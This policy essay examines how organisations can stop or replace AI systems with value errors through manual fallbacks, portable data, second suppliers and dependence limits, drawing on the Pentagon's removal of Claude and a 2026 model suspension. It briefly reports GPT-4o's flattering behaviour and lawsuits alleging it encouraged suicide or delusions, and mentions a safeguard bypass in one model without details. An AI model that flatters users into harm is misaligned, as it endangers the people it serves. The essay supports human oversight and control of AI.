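Suppose an office decides 1,000 cases a day, and each costs $20 by hand or $1 by AI. Using AI for every case cuts the daily cost from $20,000 to $1,000. Keeping 10% of cases manual adds $1,900 a day, a tenth of the saving. If the staff who handle those cases can double their output in an emergency, they can decide 200 cases a day, or 20% of the total. That is enough to cover the claimants who are about to lose their homes, while the others wait.

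But when each decision costs the office less, the number of cases grows. People who would not have bothered before now apply, and the office starts reviewing claims every month instead of every year.

| Cases a day | Decided by hand | Extra daily cost | Emergency output | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | $1,900 | 200 | 20% |
| 5,000, with the same manual staff | 100 | $1,900 | 200 | 4% |
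| 5,000, with 10% still manual | 500 | $9,500 | 1,000 | 20% |

In the second row, the office has kept the same people doing the same work, but it has lost four-fifths of its cover. To keep the cover at 20%, managers would have to hire four more caseworkers for every one they have, even though the AI could do the extra work for a twentieth of the price.

Fivefold growth is modest compared with what some AI users report. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), a news report on the securities filing of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude now writes about 90% of the code. Quantity of code is a poor measure of useful work, and growth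 at a software company may not carry over to a benefits office. But if a benefits office's caseload did grow 45-fold, its original staff would cover only about 4.4% of the cases, even working at double speed.

Caseworkers can cover an outage of a few days by doubling their output, which they can keep up for a week or two, perhaps a month. But if the office withdraws the system because of a value error, it may need its full manual service for years. Suppose each experienced caseworker can train one newcomer in three months, so the workforce doubles every three months. Going from 100 manual cases a day to 1,000 would then take about ten months, and reaching 5,000 would take about seventeen. An office that had kept no caseworkers would have nobody to train the newcomers. Deciding 5,000 cases by hand would cost $100,000 a day, five times the bill before the AI arrived, so the office would more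 likely go back to yearly reviews.

The running example helps show when a fallback is worthwhile. Keeping a tenth of the work manual in the first period gives up 0.1 of benefit but spares those cases an expected 0.08 of damage, a net loss of 0.02. Suppose the fallback cuts k from 3 to 1, and the office is certain to act on any harm it recognises. The option to stop, previously worth nothing, is then worth 0.36q. If q is 0.1, the option is worth 0.036, and the gain after subtracting the net loss is 0.016. If random assignment and careful follow-up of the manual cases raise q to 0.5, the option is worth 0.18 and the gain is 0.16. An office that keeps a fallback but never compares the results therefore misses most of the possible gain. An office that looks only at its own budget will count the 0.1 it gives up but not the damage it avoids, and will probably close the fallback.

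### What the law asks for

Laws in the EU and the US give people access to a human, usually for one decision at a time. The EU's data protection law lets people ask for human intervention in some fully automated decisions. The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. Perez reports that from January 2027, Colorado will let people who suffer an adverse decision request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A 2024 US government memorandum directed federal agencies to let people opt out of some AI systems in favour of a human where practicable. Its 2025 replacement dropped the opt-out.

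These rights help by keeping some human reviewers in work, but an office needs only enough of them for the people who ask. If 2% of claimants in the example ask for a human, the office can meet its duty with enough staff to handle 20 cases a day. If those staff had to replace the AI, they could cover only 4% of the service, even working at double speed.

Oversight rules have a similar gap, because a person can be competent to supervise a system without being able to do its work. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and stop it in a safe state, and that an organisation suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think it dangerous. (Shelby notes that, under a political agreement of May 2026, the main high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later.) The Act also tells organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority,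 so *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it says that such provisions require a human to be present without specifying how competent that human must be. The paper also proposes that organisations monitor their operators' abilities over time, and not only when they certify them, which would come closer to protecting a fallback.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping an AI system in only seven. Perez found no binding requirements about what happens to the service after a stop. American continuity rules for health data, electricity grids and banks cover emergencies and recovery, but none requires the capacity to deliver the service without AI. The EU AI Act says that backup plans "may" be one way to make a system robust.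 The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the government consider requiring a move to a backup system or an earlier version, either of which could be another AI.

A recovery plan can work against the purpose of a fallback, because it usually aims to get the normal system running again. If that system has a value error, recovery restores the error.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a duty to keep essential services going when AI is interrupted. Each sector would define its own minimum, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or keep the water running. The regulator would also need its own plan, so that it does not depend on the systems it may have to stop. A legal minimum would keep up with growing demand if lawmakers set it as a share of current demand, whereas a fixed number of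 staff would cover less and less of it, as in the example. Financial regulators have gone further than most, with rules on outages and on leaving suppliers.

### When the fallback is worse than the AI

Keeping staff in practice means serving some people without AI, and those people may get a worse service. At the detection rates in the Swedish mammography trial, a programme that screened 100,000 women and kept a tenth of them on standard reading would find about 14 fewer cancers than if it used AI for everyone. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, also covered by *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of examinations with AI and 40.4% without. The gap may be wider for harder judgements. In a test on written cases, GPT-4, which is now several generations old, scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning on its own, while doctors without it scored 74%.

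This is a serious objection to using patients for practice, and random assignment does not answer it once the better treatment is known. It is a weaker objection to having a fallback. When an organisation withdraws an AI for a value error, the alternatives to a manual service are a system it knows to be harmful or no service at all. A manual service that is somewhat worse than a sound AI can be much better than either. But if manual work covers 20% of claims and everyone else waits a year for a decision, removing a biased system that pays most people on time may do more harm than keeping it. The office might then move only the affected group of claims from the AI to its caseworkers.

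People can also practise working unaided without anyone losing the benefit of the AI. A radiologist can record a judgement before seeing the software's score, and then look again with its help. Every patient still gets the AI's check, the radiologist exercises unaided judgement every day, and the programme gets a record of where the two disagree. The extra reading time uses up some of the saving. This practice also gives weaker evidence than a hold-back group, because no patients go without the AI to show how the others would have fared. It also doesn't keep enough people in the job. Standard reading in the Swedish trial took about 80% more readings than AI-supported reading, and a programme that had let the radiologists who did those extra readings go could not return to it quickly, however well the rest had kept up their skills.

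Some AI services have no manual version to preserve. A hospital that uses AI to offer instant interpretation in ninety languages at every bedside never employed enough interpreters to take over. It can keep a few for emergencies and consent to surgery, but for everything else the only realistic substitute for a faulty AI is another supplier's AI.

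## Portable data and replaceable suppliers

A hospital that cannot go back to human interpreters may still be able to change suppliers if it can take the data the new system needs. Data portability lowers k, the exit cost, for a change of supplier. It helps less with withdrawal of the AI, though caseworkers who take over from an AI also need the records.

### What has to move

Suppose a benefits office has used one company's system to draft decisions for three years and now wants to switch to a competitor's. It would obviously take the claimants' files, but it has also built up a good deal more around the system, and much of that may be stored on the supplier's computers.

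| What has to move | What it contains | Can the office demand it under the EU's Data Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Claimants' files, decisions and what happened afterwards | Yes |
| Instructions | Prompts, rules and settings that shape the drafts | Yes |
| Test sets | Past cases with answers the office trusts | Yes, if the supplier stores them |
| Memory | Notes the system has saved from earlier work | Probably |
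| Logs | What went in, what came out and which version was running | Mostly, but not the supplier's trade secrets |
| Tool connections | Links to the case database, email and payments | Partly, through open interfaces |
| Adapted weights | The supplier's model after extra training on the office's cases | Probably not |

Some of what an office has built up loses value when it changes suppliers. Staff may have spent months adjusting their instructions to one model's quirks, and the same wording can give worse results on another. If the supplier has adapted its own model to the office's cases, the changes to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) are useless without that model, so the office should keep the training examples and make sure it can use them again.

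The test set is probably the most valuable item on the list. Without it, the office can't tell whether the new system decides better than the old one, even if it can see that the new system writes fluent drafts. A good test set includes the cases the old system got wrong, and staff should be able to run it on any supplier's product.

A careless move to a new system can also carry over a value error from the old one. If the office trains the new system on three years of the old system's decisions, the new one will learn to repeat them. Saved notes can have the same effect on a smaller scale, for example if the old system recorded that a claimant "tends to exaggerate". The records therefore need to show whether each decision came from the AI or from a caseworker working unaided.

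### What the law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to data portability since May 2018. They can obtain the personal data they have provided to an organisation in a machine-readable format and pass it to another organisation. Regulators interpret this to include data from observing a person, such as an activity history, but not conclusions the organisation has drawn, such as a risk score. The right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, so a benefits claimant generally cannot use it against a public benefits office. Because the right belongs to individuals, a person switching chatbots can use it, but an office changing suppliers has to rely on a different law.

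That law is the Data Act, whose switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. They cover cloud services, which probably include most AI models that customers reach over the internet. The notice period is at most two months, after which the supplier has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The supplier must keep the service running during the move and leave the data available for at least 30 days afterwards. Switching can therefore take up to about three months, or about nine if the supplier needs the extension.

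Suppliers may currently charge for switching, but only what it costs them. From 12 January 2027 they will be barred from charging for it, although they can still impose a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

The Data Act covers a service's input and output data, and anything else the customer has an independent right to use. It excludes suppliers' trade secrets and intellectual property, so a customer is unlikely to get adapted weights out of a supplier's private model. It also does not require a supplier of AI software to ensure that a rival's product works equally well. Suppliers of many custom-built services have lighter duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules further for older contracts.

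M-25-22, a 2025 memorandum on buying AI, directs US federal agencies to use their contracts to guard against dependence on one supplier, including by asking for portable data and models. It exempts national security systems.

### How much of the next model can an installed system use?

Replaceable parts also help an organisation that is happy with its system, because a better one may come along. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. Deploying brings in money at once, but the firm can never recover the installation cost. A pilot earns nothing directly, but it teaches the firm how to use AI. A firm that runs a pilot or waits can look at the next generation of models before deciding whether to install anything.

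If the best AI available today has quality m₀ and the best at the next date has quality M, a firm that deployed early will then be working with

m₀ + ρ(M − m₀),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of later progress that its installed system can capture without a new installation. If the firm has built its whole workflow around one model's habits, ρ is low. If it can swap the model and leave everything else in place, ρ is close to 1.

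In Tewari's numerical example, today's quality is 1 and installation costs 2. A firm that deploys earns 0.8 now and, if it captures no progress, 0.95 later, for a net loss of 0.25 after the installation cost. Captured progress adds 0.95ρ(E[M] − 1), where E[M] is the quality the firm expects at the next date. The table's values for piloting and waiting are Tewari's, and the rest are calculated from the same equations.

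| Expected quality, E[M] | Deploy with ρ = 0.2 | Deploy with ρ = 0.8 | Pilot | Wait | Deploying is best if ρ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.17 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| 1.8 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

With moderate progress, a firm that can capture half of it should deploy now. With faster progress, the same firm should run a pilot and install the better system later. Tewari claims only that the threshold falls and then rises like this with these numbers, not that it always does. More uncertainty about the next generation also favours piloting and waiting, because a firm that has not committed can take advantage of a good surprise and ignore a bad one.

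Tewari's advice on pilots fits the earlier list of what a firm must be able to move to a new supplier. A pilot is worthwhile only if what the firm learns still applies after it changes models. This favours work on tests, data access and exceptions that need human judgement over a polished demonstration on one product.

The model gives a rough value for replaceability. When E[M] is 1.8, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the best choice from a pilot worth 0.12 to a deployment worth 0.36, so the firm should pay up to 0.24 extra for the more flexible design, or 12% of the installation cost. Tewari acknowledges that flexible designs can be slower, more complicated and more expensive, but does not put a price on them.

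Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of investments Tewari may hold. The algebra is easy to check, but the numbers are illustrative and do not come from real firms.

The model also leaves out harm. Every firm in it wants the newest AI, and none has to escape from a system with a value error. The ability to upgrade and the ability to leave overlap, but an office can have the first without the second. If its only supplier keeps up with rivals and upgrades the office automatically, ρ is close to 1 even though the office could not leave.

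### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The clearest recent evidence on how long it takes to replace a deeply embedded AI supplier comes from the US military. Anthropic's Claude was the first of the most advanced models to run on the military's classified networks, through a partnership with Amazon and the data analysis company Palantir. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that suppliers allow all lawful uses of their models. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected to two of these uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack targets without human intervention.

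On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it, Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

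A replacement was nominally available within hours, when OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks, according to Scientific American. But Claude was part of Maven, a Palantir system that analyses classified data and helps to choose and rank targets, and the United States was at war with Iran. Capital Brief, citing sources who had spoken to The Washington Post, reported that Claude was still a key part of the campaign. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) also described its use after the order. This did not necessarily breach the order, since the military had six months to phase Claude out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was a priority that troops should not lose important tools in the middle of combat, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

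On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the products in use in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that work to install a different language model was under way.

The six months ended in late August. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The figure refers to classified AI work, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of September, about seven months after the order.

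Michael also said that all the Maven work had moved months earlier, but gave no date, so the exit time for Maven, the system that mattered most in combat, remains uncertain.

Officials have published little about what the change cost or how well the new models perform. Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had every reason to present the change as a success, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. An official told Vincent anonymously that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The official complained mostly about missing connections, since GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for less sensitive work, did not let staff build agents or use the AI inside their email. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI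 portal*, reported that the portal had gained two more suppliers' models on 31 August, but a wider choice of models does not supply those connections.

Michael conceded that, whatever one thought of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". His reason, similar to Tewari's, was that the model might have fallen behind its rivals.

Other organisations can't assume that this estimate of seven months applies to them. The Pentagon had a presidential order, a very large budget and rival suppliers eager for the contract, but it also had to deal with a war and with classified networks, which are slow to change. A benefits office has none of the Pentagon's advantages, but it has much less to move. The case provides no evidence about q, the chance of recognising a harmful system, because nobody removed Claude for a discovered error. The value of r was about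 as high as it can be, since the president had given the order in public.

If the reason had been a value error, the harm would have continued during the move. The formula can include this. If leaving takes up a share t of the second period and the system keeps running until then, the option to stop is worth

δµqr[(1 − t)(d − b) − k].

If each period lasts two years, seven months gives a t of about 0.29. In the running example, if detection and action are certain and there is no other exit cost, this delay lowers the value of the option from 0.54 to 0.38, so a faster move is worth paying for even when the move itself is free.

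### Nineteen days without the newest models

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with almost no warning. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to impose the order. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Fable 5 was open to the public, while The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as restricted to selected partners. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, and did so that night.

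According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had ended (quoted in Willison, 2026), and it began restoring general access the next day. It also promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release.

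For most customers this amounted to a forced rollback. All Anthropic's older models stayed available, and people who had used them on Monday could go back to them on Saturday. Three days is too short for anyone to dismiss staff or rebuild a service around a new model, so k was still close to zero. If the same order had come after two years and had also covered the older models, a customer with a single supplier would have had one evening to find another.

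Legal rights to switch are of little use at that speed. Switching within the Data Act's three months depends on the supplier keeping the service running during the move, which a government order may prevent. A customer needs a second system that is already connected and has passed its tests, even if it normally handles only a few cases. The customer also needs its own logs. Anthropic's statement says the company requires customer data from Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, but an office may need to check a decision after six years.

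The suspension also shows how fast a maker can withdraw a model that runs on computers under its control. Anthropic objected to an order to recall a product that, in its words, served "hundreds of millions of people", but complied within hours. That speed would have been welcome if the fault had been a dangerous error in the model's values.

### When the replacement has the same fault

In both cases, one AI system replaced another. That works if the fault or dispute involves only one supplier, but the fault in the biased health score was common to the whole industry.

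To put this in the formula, let c be the chance that the replacement has the same harmful error. After a switch, the office expects b − cd in the second period, less the exit cost, where it would otherwise have got b − d. The option to switch is worth

δµqr[(1 − c)d − k],

compared with δµqr(d − b − k) for withdrawal. If the two exits cost the same, switching is better only if c is below b/d, which is one in four in the running example. If suppliers' errors were independent and one system in five is harmful, c would already be 0.2. There is very little room for correlation. With k = 1 and certain detection and action, switching is worth 0.40 when c is 0.2, but 0.18 when c is 0.5, and nothing once c reaches 0.75.

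Switching suppliers usually costs much less than returning to manual work, so it can be the better choice at a higher c. If k is 3 for withdrawal and 1 for a switch, withdrawal is worth nothing and a switch is worth something at any c below 0.75.

There seem to be no measurements of c for value errors, but researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used two large public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. On one of the collections, they did so about 60% of the time, far more often than random guessing would produce. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, which are the ones customers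 would want to switch between.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose answers had since become known. It measured error as the model's forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that the errors are correlated because the models learned from much of the same internet text, were refined with similar human feedback, and share a basic design.

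That correlation probably overstates the problem. Two forecasters who work independently may both sensibly give an event a 70% chance. Both then have an error of 0.7 if it doesn't happen and −0.3 if it does, so their errors match perfectly even though neither did anything wrong. According to the paper, some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. GPT-4o is now an old model. The multiple-choice results are better evidence, because a wrong answer there is clearly a mistake.

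*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that the number of suppliers is a poor measure of diversity and that one has to compare how the models behave. Two suppliers may sell the same model under different names. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work which found that systems built from shared components tend to exclude the same people. If an office's new supplier uses the same underlying model as the old one, the new system may well reject a claimant whom the old system wrongly rejected.

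The correlation could be higher or lower for value errors than for wrong answers to exam questions. It is likely to be high where the whole industry has adopted the same target, as with the health scores, or trains its models on users' approval. It could be low if the error came from one company's unusual choice of data.

An office that has already found the error can run the claims that the old system got wrong on each candidate and reject any candidate that repeats the mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar when they compared the health score with illness. This check is the main reason to keep a test set that works on any supplier's product, though it works only for known errors. Some customers try to find unknown errors by sending the same cases to two suppliers and looking at where the results differ, but this misses any error that both systems share.

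### Safeguards are replaceable too

Practices that make it easier to remove a harmful system also make it easier to remove a system for any other reason. The Pentagon, for example, objected to the limits that Anthropic placed on Claude's use and did not accuse Claude of making bad decisions.

People disagree about whether that removal corrected an error or created one. The Pentagon argued that a private supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic during the summer, but in September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, Vincent reports. In October 17 former senior officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a new hearing. They argued that the risk label was a pretext for punishing the company, and that the Pentagon had not explained why it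 should have the power of mass surveillance.

In the formula, d is the damage as the organisation counts it. If a department regards a supplier's safeguard as damage, a low k helps it get rid of the safeguard. A value error, however, is defined by what the people a system serves would want on reflection, and a customer can be wrong about that. Replaceable suppliers therefore give the customer more power, whether or not its judgement is right. Scientific American reports that OpenAI, the new supplier in this case, first accepted the Pentagon's terms and then, under pressure from its staff and the public, hastily added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

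This is not a good reason to make suppliers hard to leave, since lock-in protects bad systems as well as good safeguards. But a law that binds the customer will protect an important safeguard better than a term in one supplier's contract, because the law still applies after the customer changes suppliers.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some companies let anyone download a model's weights. A customer with a copy can run the model on its own computers or hire any of several firms to run it, so no supplier can cut off its access. It can also keep a version for as long as it likes, even after the maker retires it, and return to that version years later if an update turns out to be harmful. A hospital that adapted the weights to its own patients could keep the adapted weights too.

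The maker cannot recall a downloaded model. If Fable's weights had been available for download, the order of 12 June could have stopped Anthropic's own service but not the copies. A maker that discovers a value error in a downloadable model can publish a warning and a better version, but each user then has to decide whether to act. So r depends mostly on one company when a model is hosted, but on thousands of organisations when it is downloaded, and some of them will never read the warning or may not know that a product they bought contains the model.

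Removing such a model from a whole economy would probably take longer than removing Claude from the Pentagon. The Pentagon was replacing one company's products under a single command, whereas many separate firms would have to find the model in their own software and in what they buy from others. A firm that had kept its own tests and designed its systems so that the model could be replaced could do its part much faster, but the country as a whole would take as long as its slowest firms.

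### What replaceability costs

An organisation that wants to keep its suppliers replaceable has to do without some features that only one supplier offers. If only one company's model can search case files in a certain way, a benefits office must either leave that feature unused or accept losing it when it changes supplier. The organisation might also miss out on a discount for giving all its business to one supplier.

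Keeping a second supplier ready can be inexpensive. Suppose the office uses AI to decide 1,000 claims a day at $1 each, and also sends 50 of them to a second system at the same price. That adds $50 a day, or $12,500 over 250 working days. If an engineer's time to maintain the connections and tests costs another $50,000, the total is $62,500 a year. Deciding a tenth of the claims by hand, as in the earlier example of a non-AI fallback, would cost $475,000. However, a second supplier gives no protection against an error that both suppliers' systems make, so an office that can afford only one of these precautions has to consider how likely such an error is.

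Using a second supplier also puts claimants' medical and financial records at another company, where criminals could steal them. The office can reduce this risk by running a downloadable model on its own computers or by removing names before it sends test cases, but removing names does not work when other details identify the person.

Besides the expense, an office that frequently switches systems has to repeat the staged introduction for each new one. As with frequent model updates, it will also struggle to trace an error that surfaces slowly to the system that caused it.

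## Limiting how far institutions depend on AI

An office with portable data and a tested second supplier can still find, after a few years, that AI has become too hard to give up. The exit cost, k, grows while a system runs, usually without anyone deciding that it should. Limits on institutional dependence are rules that slow this growth or stop it at a chosen point. They matter most for errors that surface slowly, because k can then grow for years before anyone has a reason to stop using the system.

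### How leaving becomes more expensive

Suppose a benefits office starts using an AI system to decide claims. In the first year, the office could return to its old method within weeks. Then experienced caseworkers retire without being replaced, and managers rewrite procedures around the system. The office drops the page of the claim form where people explained their circumstances, because the AI asks follow-up questions instead. By the third year, switching off the software would not bring back the old method, because its form, timetable and training course no longer exist.

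Meanwhile, other departments connect their own software to the system. The housing department uses the system's estimates of household income, and the debt team uses its warnings about who may not repay. Each connection saves work. But if twelve other systems rely on the AI's output, and each independently has a 95% chance of working properly without it, the chance that all twelve will is only about 54%. Tran describes a similar problem for a public service that wants to leave its cloud provider. It may have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets, replace the tools that check identities and detect faults, rebuild any models it has adapted, and retrain its staff.

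People outside the office adapt to the system too. Claimants plan around a same-day decision, landlords accept tenants on the basis of one, and advice charities learn which wording the system accepts. Eventually some people have a stake in keeping the system, including managers who promised savings, staff whose job is to supervise it, and claimants whom it pays quickly. Most of them have good reasons, but anyone who proposes withdrawing the system in year six will face opposition they would not have faced in year one.

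Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, describe institutional dependence on AI as a loop. The more tasks an organisation gives a system, the better the system fits everything around it, which is a reason to give it more tasks. This is a standard argument about increasing returns, and they offer no data on how strong the loop is.

### Exit cost against detection lag

In the running example, a harmful system yields a benefit b = 1 and does damage d = 4 in each period, so leaving pays only while k is below 3. Suppose k starts at 0.5 and grows by a fraction g each year. It reaches 3 after

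ln(3/0.5) / ln(1 + g)

years. The table compares this with a detection lag of six years, roughly how long the biased health score ran before the audit appeared. The last column assumes that the first period lasts six years and that the organisation is certain to recognise harm and act on it.

| Growth of k per year | Years until leaving no longer pays | k after six years | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
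| 10% | 18.8 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 2.41 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 5.3 | 3.76 | 0 |

If the cost k grows at 40%, the evidence arrives about eight months too late, but at 20% the organisation has almost four years to spare. Slowing the growth helps more than starting from a lower cost, since halving the 40% rate gains four and a half years and halving the starting cost gains about two.

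These growth rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured real ones. Real exit costs probably rise in jumps, for example when the last person who can train new caseworkers leaves. The limit of 3 also includes the damage from only one more period. If the organisation would otherwise keep the system for two more periods, leaving is worthwhile until k reaches 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, which takes 7.2 years at 40% growth. A manager who looks only at the next budget may therefore wrongly conclude that the office is trapped.

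### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many users objected strongly and immediately when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update it had rolled back in April 2025. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warm manner and wrote about it as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have it back, and OpenAI soon restored it for them.

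OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Thousands of people protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface at that point. The 0.1% figure understates the remaining attachment, because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% may have meant several hundred thousand people.

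In August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o for everybody overnight. By February, most users had spent six months with newer models, which OpenAI had made warmer in response to complaints. Giving up GPT-4o had become easier because OpenAI had stopped making it the default and had offered a substitute. An organisation that expects resistance to withdrawing a system could also make the change easier by closing the system to new users well before removing it from existing ones.

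That is a slow way to deal with an error in a model's values, since the harm continues in the meantime. By the time of the second attempt, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicide or delusions. Many of the model's defenders valued the same warmth that critics considered dangerous. Current users' wishes are therefore an unreliable guide to what they would want on reflection, though it would be arrogant to ignore them. The case is also weak evidence of how people would react to giving up AI for a task altogether, because these users lost one model and kept access to others. People who lost AI entirely for a task would probably resist more.

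### What to limit and how to measure it

An organisation can limit its dependence in several ways, and each needs a measure that is hard to satisfy on paper alone.

| Limit | What to measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of decisions or regions given to AI | Share decided without AI, weighted by what is at stake | Slows the growth of k, and can raise q |
| Ban on relying on a single supplier | Largest share of critical work that depends on one company, including the model and cloud service underneath | Lowers k for a change of supplier |
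| Retained legal authority and staff | Whether the organisation can stop the system without outside consent, and how many staff decided cases unaided this month | Raises r and lowers k |
| Required exit plan | Time and money the last rehearsal took | Lowers k |
| Delay before irreversible actions | Share of those actions that reviewers cancel during the delay | Lowers d |

Unless the rule weights claims by difficulty, an office could meet a 20% minimum for human decisions by giving its caseworkers the easiest 20% of claims. An office could also comply with a ban on relying on a single supplier by buying two products that run on the same model.

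A cap on the share of decisions is also expensive. Suppose AI may decide only 80% of claims, and that this reduces the growth of k from 40% to 20% a year. The office gives up a fifth of the 0.38 that full adoption is worth, or 0.076. In return it gets a usable option to leave, worth

0.9 × 0.2 × qr × (0.8 × 3 − 1.49) ≈ 0.163qr.

So the cap is worthwhile only if qr, the chance that the office both recognises the harm in time and acts on it, is above about 47%. For an exit plan costing 0.05 that slowed the growth of k equally well, the threshold would be about 18%. A cap looks more worthwhile if the claims left to caseworkers also serve as a hold-back group. A cap on regions works in the same way, and keeps the old procedures and connections in use in some places.

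Delays help even if the office can never stop using the AI. Suppose the AI may recommend stopping someone's housing payments, but the payments continue for two weeks while a caseworker checks the recommendation. If the checks reduce d from 4 to 3, the value of adopting an irreversible system doubles from 0.38 to 0.76. This depends on caseworkers actually reviewing the recommendations. If they cancel none in a year, either the system is excellent or nobody is reading them, and the office should put some deliberate mistakes in the queue to find out which. Shu and Wei would bar AI from making irreversible decisions at all. Their proof that this keeps people in control is weak, since it more or less assumes the conclusion, but the rule is sensible for actions such as demolishing a house, where correcting the decision later is of little use.

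### Exit plans for banks

Financial regulators have the most developed rules on dependence. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers all kinds of digital services, including AI. If a service supports a critical or important function, a bank or insurer must have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its legal duties or harming its service to clients. The plan must identify alternatives, and the firm must test and review it. Before signing a contract, the firm must also consider how easily it could replace the supplier and how much it already relies on that supplier.

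DORA does not cap how much work a firm may outsource or require it to use several suppliers. EU supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. As a last resort, national authorities can order a financial firm to suspend its use of a listed supplier's service. This power raises r, but a regulator would hesitate to use it on a bank that could not cope without the service.

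The UK has a similar regime for suppliers it calls critical third parties. Parliament created the regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026) explains. The Treasury chose the first four suppliers, and regulators began overseeing them on 13 July 2026. The four are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). In November the Treasury added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

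Regulators can set resilience standards for these suppliers and require them to test how they would cope with particular scenarios and to report serious incidents. PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026) notes that banks must still assess their suppliers and prepare backup plans.

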